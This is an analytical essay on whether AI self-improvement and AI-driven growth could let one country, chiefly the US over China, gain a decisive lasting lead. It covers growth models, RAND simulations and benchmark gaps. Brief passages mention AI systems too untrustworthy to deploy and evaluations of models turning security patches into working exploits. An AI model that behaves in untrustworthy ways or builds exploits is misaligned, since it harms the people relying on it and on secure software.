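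Eth and Davidson think the time needed to train models would delay an explosion but not prevent it. If software became 30 times as efficient, a company could use part of the gain to train a model with ten times as much effective computing and the rest to finish in a third of the time. Ord accepts that training can get quicker but expects training time to reach some minimum. In that case, he thinks progress would speed up while AI took over more of the research, then settle at a fast but steady rate, and finally flatten as it approached some limit, such as the amount of useful data or the best that current kinds of algorithm can do.

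This is a good argument against infinite progress, which hardly anyone expects, but it is much less reassuring about a contest between states. Ord observes that making AI progress ten times faster, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of advances every year. A rival six months behind would then be five years behind at today's pace. Ord himself says that self-improvement would widen the gap to such a rival and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

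The minimum generation time still affects how large that gap can become. A rival six months behind is two generations behind if each generation takes three months, but thirteen behind if each takes two weeks. A plateau in the leader's progress would also give the follower a chance to catch up, unless the leader had already used its advantage.

### AI doing AI research in 2026

The kind of explosion Eth and Davidson describe requires AI to do practically all the research. Partial automation helps, but the remaining human work limits the speedup. If AI takes over 95% of the tasks, people can put 20 times as much effort into the other 5%, and research can go at most about 20 times faster until AI learns to do some of those tasks too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating progress that makes AI more efficient at tasks it can already do from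 progress that reduces the share of tasks only people can do. The model leaves out the compute bottleneck, so an explosion it predicts could still stall in practice for lack of chips.

Anthropic has published the most direct measure of the human share. In September 2026 the company reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and work that Claude "led" could still involve human help. The company has also reported finding no sustained doubling of research speed. This is compatible with the 26% figure, because even if AI did that share of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 35% faster. To double research speed this way, AI would have to take over half of the work.

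OpenAI said on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such an intern removes much of the labour of running experiments, but people still choose which ideas to test.

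The writer and technologist Ramez Naam made the sceptical case the same month in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* On his reading, performance on OpenAI's real research tasks has been flat. Naam's evidence and Anthropic's come from different companies and measure different things, so both could be right. AI may be taking over more of the routine work while making little progress on the hardest problems. Similarly, in software development, AI has multiplied the code that programmers write without a matching rise in finished products. More than 20 researchers took the prospect of much faster progress seriously in another September paper. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI would be automating months-long research projects by mid-2028.

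Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, come closest to combining such evidence into a single test. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stopped growing. In their basic model, better algorithms affect future research in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, which makes it a better researcher. The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is:

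**direct effect of better algorithms on further progress + (effect of better algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on further progress) > 1**

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the first term alone has been well below 1, so steady progress has needed ever more researchers. An explosion in AI would therefore have to come from the terms in brackets, which are multiplied together, so a low value for either weakens the whole feedback loop.

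Cunningham and colleagues measure AI progress with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that each point has added around 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point rise would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about 4 times at the 15% threshold. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" but appear to be strengthening, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

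The 9% is a rough calculation that depends on what engineers say about their own productivity, and people can easily misjudge that. The result also concerns AI improving without any growth in chips or staff, whereas both are growing now. AI progress could speed up for several years without meeting the condition. But such progress would depend on continued investment, and power supplies, capital or regulation could slow it. (Faster economic growth could in turn pay for more chips, which is a separate and slower loop.)

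Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might improve quickly at AI research without improving much at anything else. Systems could become excellent at tuning training methods, where results are easy to score, while remaining mediocre at work whose quality is harder to judge. A country ahead in that narrow skill would gain little economic or military strength from it. Ord has a similar worry about relying on tasks with checkable answers, and doubts that even unlimited compute would make today's kinds of AI good at tasks without them.

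More precise measurements would help, though perhaps not enough. Ord shows that nobody can use returns over a limited period to confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of future growth. The 9% could therefore pass 15% next year and fall back later, or stay below it for a while and then climb. He thinks companies should have to report how long each generation takes, especially the main training stages. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide spending between staff and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

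## Whether one economy could outgrow its rivals

A lead in AI could also compound through the wider economy if income from using AI pays for more chips, power stations and robots. This slower loop could work even if AI never became able to improve itself.

Ordinary growth does not widen the gap in this way. If two economies both grow by 3% a year and one starts out 50% larger, it will still be 50% larger in a century. The larger economy pulls away only if its size makes it grow faster.

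Tom Davidson, who helped to develop the calculations about *r*, considers this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He leaves military force aside and asks whether the leading AI country could end up producing more than 99% of the world's output. His equation for an economy's output after *t* years is:

**Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)**

Y₀ is the starting output and *k* sets the strength of the feedback. The growth rate is *k* times output, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. Suppose *k* is 0.001 and two economies start with outputs of 30 and 20. The larger grows at 3% a year at first and the smaller at 2%.

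| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 43 | 25 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 6 |
| 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 51 |

About four months after the last row, the larger economy becomes infinite, so this equation breaks down, as the one for software does. Most of the gap opens in the final few years. The smaller economy is on the same path, nearly 17 years behind, and would grow the same way if the leader let it.

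Davidson expects growth to accelerate after AGI because a country that also had capable robots could use its income to build millions of extra workers, which would produce the income to build more. Rich countries cannot do this today. He thinks output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to leave the rest far behind, compared with roughly every 30 years in recent history. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

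### Trade, suppliers, copying and precedent

Countries that trade grow partly as one economy, but the equation treats each country as if it did not trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded among themselves, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

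Davidson thinks the United States could pass 50% of world output by leading in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. (A quarter share cannot rise eightfold, so he must mean output relative to the rest of the world's. Multiplying 25 by eight gives 200 against 75, or 73% of the total.) However, the United States later overtook Britain, which weakens the precedent. Outgrowing rivals would be easier for a coalition, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. Davidson thinks China could also pass 50% if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-out. China's economy is smaller than America's at market exchange rates but larger after adjusting for prices, so it isn't obvious which of the two the basic equation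 favours.

No country makes everything its growth requires. To produce more chips on its own, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, already knows. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that had produced more than half of world output would still produce more than half, so it could threaten to stop trading and demand terms that let it pull ahead. Alternatively, it could gradually reduce its dependence on trade.

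He thinks a leader might accept this loss because it would be brief, but how brief depends on how fast the economy is already growing. An economy that falls to a third of its size needs about 1.6 doublings to recover. That takes 11 days if output doubles every week and 19 months if it doubles every year, but nearly 50 years at the historical rate. The leader might also lose a larger fraction of its output than its rivals. If the United States had 60% of world output and lost two-thirds of its own output while the rest of the world lost one-third, the American share would fall to 43%.

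Davidson finds one objection fairly convincing, which is that followers can copy technologies the leader has to discover. Japan and China did this when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. He doubts that a government could stop such copying. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 made similar systems much easier to reproduce, even without a copy of the model. Foreign developers can also distill any model that a company sells access to, and take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

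American companies would also have strong commercial reasons to sell the technology abroad. AI that can't do physical work is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and human labor, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI telling workers in Germany how to build better robots with existing German machines. Those robots would then be in Germany, and so would the next generation that they build. The US government could ban such sales, but that would make the United States poorer in absolute terms and might drive customers to Chinese AI companies. A ban therefore works best if the United States already has the large lead in AI that the ban is supposed to secure.

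Outgrowing the world might also set a dangerous precedent. If 51 people out of 100 formed a bloc and left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a coalition together, and that a single country's government could prevent its regions from breaking away.

He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country, whether the United States or China, probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through "a concerted and well-coordinated effort to prevent technological diffusion". He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on chips until authoritarian countries fall behind. He also considers the possibility that a small group seizes power and uses obedient AI to control the economy.

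Even if one economy outgrew its rivals, its lead might be temporary, because it would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming the solar system's resources first, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Current policy could not plan for a contest over those resources.

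### RAND's model

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the think tank RAND, studies the same question with a model of two economies, a leader and a follower. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower's policies cannot restore the balance. A companion RAND post with the same title points out that two countries could have equally good AI while one became much richer from using it.

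The model divides the gap in income per head into three parts:

**income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology-quality gap + deployment gap)**

Technology quality is how productive each unit of labour is, and deployment is how much labour AI adds across the economy. Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's level and the follower's, so adding the gaps means multiplying the ratios. If the leader has twice the follower's level of technology, deployment and capital, its income per head is about 3.2 times the follower's. Higher productivity also attracts investment, and if capital adjusts fully to the gaps in technology and deployment, the income ratio rises to 4.

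Several feedbacks can widen these gaps:

- Using AI widely produces data and experience that improve it.
- Better AI is worth using more widely.
- Higher income pays for more chips and data centres, which allow more AI to run.
- Better AI may help to build better AI directly, as in an intelligence explosion.

Copying, saturated markets and the follower's own investment work in the other direction. When hardware is plentiful, a lead can grow without an intelligence explosion if:

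**effect of use on quality × effect of quality on use > rate at which the technology gap closes × rate at which the deployment gap closes**

Sytsma illustrates the possibilities with four example cases, all starting from the same six-month advantage. The middle columns give the model's yearly rates.

| Case | Technology gap on its own | Effect of use on quality | Effect of quality on use | Result over 20 years |
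|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | Closes at 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | The economies return to parity |
| Intelligence explosion | Widens at 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Rapid divergence |
| Development flywheel | Closes at 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Similar divergence in income |
| Stable gap | Closes at 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | A lasting but limited gap |

In the flywheel case, copying alone would halve the technology gap in about three and a half years. The lead still grows because the product of the two feedbacks, 0.81, exceeds the product of the two closing rates, 0.04. The stable-gap case also meets this condition for growth, with 0.08 against 0.0225. Its gap stays limited only because hardware is scarce, and AI cannot improve through use without chips to run it.

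Scarce hardware does not always protect the follower. If the leader reinvests enough of its income in chips and data centres, it eases its own shortage faster than the follower can. The shortage then holds the follower back, because only the richer country can afford to overcome it.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing most of its numbers at random from wide ranges. The leader's initial advantage lasted between 3 and 24 months before fading, and capital adjusted quickly in half the runs and slowly in the other half. Averaged over all these settings, the results after 20 years were:

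| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The lead fades | 21% |
| The lead grows but does not reach a hundredfold income gap | 28% |
| The leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's | 51% |

The last share ranged from 39%, with a three-month advantage and slow capital, to 62%, with a two-year advantage and fast capital. A leader that starts level with the follower has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to open a hundredfold gap in 20 years. A tenth of its income, spent on AI hardware, would then be ten times the follower's entire output. In the middle group, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. Sytsma counts these runs as decisive because the gap is still widening, but 20 years would give the follower plenty of time to change course.

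Sytsma attributes 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps (96%) to runs with an intelligence explosion, in which technology improves itself, 80 to the reinvestment of income in hardware, and 2 to the development flywheel alone. Few gaps come from the flywheel alone, partly because growing use soon leads to a shortage of hardware, and reinvestment then becomes the main cause. Gaps with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold, and the others took longer.

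Sytsma also tested how the follower could respond once the leader was five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" combines tight limits on advanced chips with restrictions on the leader's supply chains and infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards, procurement bans and similar rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows the share of hundredfold gaps that each response prevented.

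| Response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Acting earlier helps most against an intelligence explosion. In that scenario, strong denial prevents about 25% of the hundredfold gaps if the follower acts early, but this share falls quickly as the gap widens. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than force. His results support this less well without an explosion, because strong denial works almost equally well at a range of early dates, while weak denial prevents far fewer cases. Those results also come from only about 80 runs.

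The policies do not fit the present rivalry well. In the model, the follower uses chip controls against the leader, whereas Washington has used them to hold back a follower. If China fell behind, it would need comparable control over something that American AI depended on.

### Why the share of runs is not a probability

The 51% is the share of the chosen range of numbers for which the winner of an AI race becomes a hundred times richer than the loser. The model gives every part of that range equal weight, but nobody knows how likely each part is in the real world, so the 51% should not be read as the chance of that outcome.

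The most influential parameter by far determines whether a technology gap tends to shrink on its own through copying or grow through an intelligence explosion. Sytsma draws it from a range of −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, so the choice of range alone puts an intelligence explosion in about 62% of the runs, and in this model every lead in those runs keeps growing. Of these roughly 2,500 runs, 78% reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5% of the other 1,500.

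Sytsma gets the upper end of the range from a rough calculation. He takes Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automation would speed up software research, and assumes that a quarter of the extra speed would remain as a gap between the two countries after copying. If only a twentieth remained, the upper end would be about 0.1, and about a quarter of the runs would contain an intelligence explosion. Even if runs with and without an explosion each reached a hundredfold gap as often as before, the overall share reaching it would fall from 51% to about 24%. It would probably fall further, because weaker explosions take longer. The headline result therefore depends heavily on an assumption about copying, and the speed at which China has copied American AI so far is better evidence on that point.

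The model also assumes that followers keep copying at the same proportional rate however far behind they are. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever. He leaves out trade in goods and services as well, although it was the first complication Davidson raised.

Sytsma also assumes that AI substitutes perfectly for human labour, so a country can keep adding AI workers without being held back by a shortage of people. In an appendix, he relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive advantage remains possible, but AI adds less to output where human work still matters. He did not rerun the 4,000 simulations with the relaxed assumption, so its effect on the 51% is unknown.

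Finally, the AI in the model always does what its operators intend. In practice, a leader may have to hold back systems it cannot trust, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and a country that deployed them anyway could damage its own economy. Alignment failures could therefore shrink or erase a lead at the point where it grows fastest in the model.

Sytsma does not present the results as a forecast, and he leaves open whether an economic advantage would bring military or political control. His more durable finding is that a lead could widen without an intelligence explosion, though the simulations suggest that this rarely produces an extreme gap within 20 years.

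### Weak links

Many economists doubt that growth will explode, because production depends on many different tasks and the slowest hold back the rest. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

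According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Philippe Aghion and his co-authors found in 2017 that the sectors that are hardest to improve still limit growth, even if AI can replace people in generating ideas.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

**new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))**

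Here *s* is the automated tasks' share of GDP, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ, meaning tasks are poor substitutes for one another. The table shows how much the result depends on that choice.

| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
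| Half of all paid work, a third of GDP | +19% | +50% | +238% |

If the leader alone had AI that could do half of all paid work without limit, its economy would make a one-time gain of 19% relative to the follower's. That would matter, but it is far from a hundredfold gap. However, if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, were 1 or more, the gain would be infinite.

Jones and Tonetti simulate the spread of automation in two ways. In the first simulation, AI continues the pattern of past automation, and growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per head in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth reaches 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people, in which case growth eventually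 slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

These growth rates determine how much richer a head start makes a country. At 2.5% annual growth, a country two years ahead of its rival on the same path is 5% richer. At the 2040 rate in the faster simulation, it is about 20% richer. If output doubled every year, which is Davidson's estimate for physical capital soon after AGI, the leading country would be four times as rich. Even at that rate, it would need a lead of more than six and a half years to be a hundred times as rich.

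Jones and Tonetti's figures are preliminary. Their history of automation relies on asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over each year, a method they call a "heroic measurement". The past may also be a poor guide to systems that can learn new tasks quickly. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks.

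Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) describe much faster growth in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, better technology in one field speeds up research in others, and higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if these two feedbacks together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

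The two sides come closest to agreeing on that condition. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes once machines take over the last tasks that need people. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), Sytsma found the largest gains, at least 25 percentage points of extra growth by 2045, when AI agents made up 90% or more of the research workforce. Partial use brought much smaller benefits. The dispute is therefore mainly about how soon AI can do the remaining work, much of which is physical. Trammell and Korinek conclude from a review of growth models that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not. AI can prove theorems but cannot yet cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, so it is much closer to automating research than production.

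CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, points out that AGI adds to a country's power only if it can do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. For example, a robot that can rewire a house does little for the economy if an electrician costs less.

Jones warns that the bottlenecks, or weak links, that delay AI's benefits may also speed up its dangers, because an attacker has to break only one link. AI that is superhuman at writing software might add less than 1% to GDP in his and Tonetti's calculation, but someone could still use it to hack the financial system.

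## How large the American lead is and how fast it is copied

A lead can compound, through AI research or the wider economy, only if the rival copies more slowly than the leader advances. This is the fourth step of the strong claim. Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has come from the United States. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

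### Measuring the gap

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), both government bodies, run their own tests of Chinese models. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so testers can run them on their own machines. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. The British results on cyber tasks are from Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own estimate, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, adds a figure for October.

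| Source | Models | Distance behind the American frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | 4 months on average |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
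| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, so China narrowed the gap in the first half of 2026.

Estimates of the lag differ partly because there is no single way to define it. Companies release models weeks or months apart, and a Chinese model rarely scores exactly the same as an earlier American one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, lists three ways to measure the lag: from the release of the American model that scored just above the Chinese one, from the release of the one that scored just below, or by comparing trend lines. The three methods give different lags for Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in April 2026. It scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and GPT-5 had scored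 150.0 more than eight months earlier. The top American score in Epoch's table at the time was 157.7, which is 6.1 points above Kimi K2.6. Epoch finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so this gap equals a little over five months. By the same conversion, Epoch's average gap of 8 points for open-weight models equals seven months rather than four.

The choice of tests matters even more. Z.ai said GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's scores support this on some tests and contradict it on others.

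| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (SMT 2025) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Fixing software faults, public test (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Translating programs into another language, secret test (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Building cyberattacks, public test (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

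Companies can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. But secrecy can't fully explain why some tests show larger gaps than others, because GLM-5.2 also scored only about half as much as GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, which anyone can download. Easy tests also understate the gap, because models that get nearly everything right receive similar scores.

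The best-known comparison is therefore the least informative about the lead. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models within 2.7% of each other, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record, which cannot be right if both figures measure the same thing. A small difference in scores may take a month or a year to close, and it does not show how much more work the better model can do.

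A single release can also change the ranking for a few weeks. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, it beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a comparison of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and took third place in the overall ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a much larger gap in cyber capabilities. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 never managed the most serious kind of exploit, which the best American models achieved on 20 of 41 tasks.

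The gap had probably widened again by late November, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, which lowered Chinese scores slightly, so some of the change since July comes from the new tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* estimates that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

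All these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before launch, the real lead is three months longer than the public one, unless Chinese companies hold theirs back for as long. For released models, most of the 2026 evidence is consistent with a Chinese lag of four to nine months, and the higher figures are more plausible for difficult work.

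### What a lag in months is worth

If capability doubles at a steady rate, a lag translates into a ratio:

**leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)**

| Capability doubles every | 4 months behind | 7 months behind | 9 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 4 months | 2 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 2 months | 4 | 11 | 23 |

METR's time horizon has recently doubled every three or four months, so by that measure the middle row is closest to the present. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks half as long. If AI began to speed up its own development, the bottom row might apply.

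Some abilities matter once a model passes a fixed threshold, and for those the date it does so matters more than the ratio. Epoch had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. If the best American models could do the same six months earlier, the United States would have had six months to use the ability or prepare for others having it before anyone could download it.

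### Compute, power and people

The two countries are strong in different inputs to AI. The table's compute figures come from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and most of the rest comes from Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Graylin spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies and now writes for the Asia Society in New York. The figures for American spending plans come from the Financial Times and cover Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

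| Input | Evidence | Ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined | United States |
| AI chips | Chinese designs are one to two generations behind | United States |
| Capital spending | Four American companies planned about $725 billion for 2026, and China's build-out is a fraction of America's | United States |
| Electricity | China adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined | China |
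| Researchers | China produces about half the world's AI researchers and over 40% of AI papers | China, by number |
| Industrial robots | China accounts for 54% of new installations | China |

Compute probably matters most for building frontier models. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute as training Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released about six months later, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Electricity and robots matter more for using AI. China cannot use spare power to train models without chips, but if it obtained the chips, it could probably connect them to the grid faster than the United States could.

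Counts of Chinese AI researchers overstate China's advantage, because many of those researchers work in America. Epoch AI reports that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Junior researchers earn around twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans who say China is catching up often wrongly treat "resources as useful capabilities". That is a good objection to using China's electricity supply as evidence about its models, but a weaker one if the contest is over deployment.

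### How a lead leaks

Publication is the oldest route for copying, and it can keep a follower close but cannot put it ahead. Companies publish less than they used to, but rivals can learn from an announcement alone that something is possible and worth the effort. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. A company that learned a new method on the day of a rival's launch would still need to train its own model, which Epoch estimates would take about three months. That is close to the smallest gap between the two countries since 2023, which Epoch puts at four months.

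Publishing a model's weights lets others copy it completely, but the leading American companies keep their best models closed, so more Chinese technology now reaches America this way than the reverse. Graylin gives the example of Cursor, an American coding company that adapted the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and presented the result as its own. Openness also helps Chinese companies learn from one another. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission credits openness with letting China innovate close to the frontier despite its shortage of compute.

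People take knowledge with them when they change jobs, but they move in both directions, and the richer American laboratories can outbid others for the best people.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, probably helps Chinese companies most. It takes little data by industry standards. About four billion tokens (word fragments) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and Epoch calculates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other American agencies said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times. Google complained that someone had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to work out how it reasons, Fast Company Middle East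 reported.

Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute a company needs by a factor of several, but not by a factor of ten. If it reduced the compute needed by a factor of three, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about 3.3-fold. Distillation also works badly when the student model is much smaller than the teacher. A model with 32 billion parameters that learned from R1 scored 72.6% on a mathematics exam, not far below R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. A company also cannot distil capabilities that it cannot access. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for K3's weakness in cyberattacks. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards that block much of this work, which leaves little to copy.

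Graylin replies that laboratories everywhere distil one another's models and that a country with so many researchers and papers can't owe most of its progress to theft. He is probably right that distillation doesn't explain all of that progress. But it does seem to help Chinese models, since Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is now struggling with American companies' efforts to block it.

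Theft of a finished model would close the gap at once, because the thief would skip the research and the training. Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI employee who made the fullest case for decisive advantage, thinks the laboratories' security is too poor to prevent it. Graylin points to reports of unauthorised people using Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and to a leak of the source code for the company's programming tool. But a stolen model would lose value quickly. With capability doubling every four months, the leader would have a model twice as good four months later. The thief would also need enough chips to run the stolen model. Stolen training methods would stay useful for longer.

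### DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, in January 2025.

DeepSeek mainly copied an idea from OpenAI, which had shown that a model could learn to reason by trial and error. OpenAI kept the details of its method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users, but once other companies knew the method worked, several produced their own versions within months. People still dispute how far DeepSeek also trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

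DeepSeek introduced techniques that made AI cheaper to train and run. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the working record a model keeps of a text, so the model needs less memory. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that beat the group's average. This removes the need for the second model that older methods used to estimate how well each attempt was going. DeepSeek published both techniques and R1's weights, so American companies could use them too.

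Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and speculates that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. The figure of about $5.6 million that alarmed investors came from DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model it built R1 on, and covered only V3's final training run. DeepSeek left out its earlier research and experiments, although AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. Epoch thinks many of the claims about R1's low cost are overstated.

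R1 was also further behind than its reputation suggests. An updated version from May 2025 scored 142.2 on Epoch's index, just below o1, which was five months older and scored 142.7. By then OpenAI had released o3, which scored 147. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming tasks that produced Anthropic's revenue, which makes them a more serious commercial threat than R1 was.

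### Export controls

Washington applied its October 2022 controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment to foreign companies too, including Dutch and Japanese equipment makers. It later lowered the performance threshold above which a chip needed a licence and blacklisted many more Chinese firms. In April 2025 it banned sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but later that year it cleared the more powerful H200.

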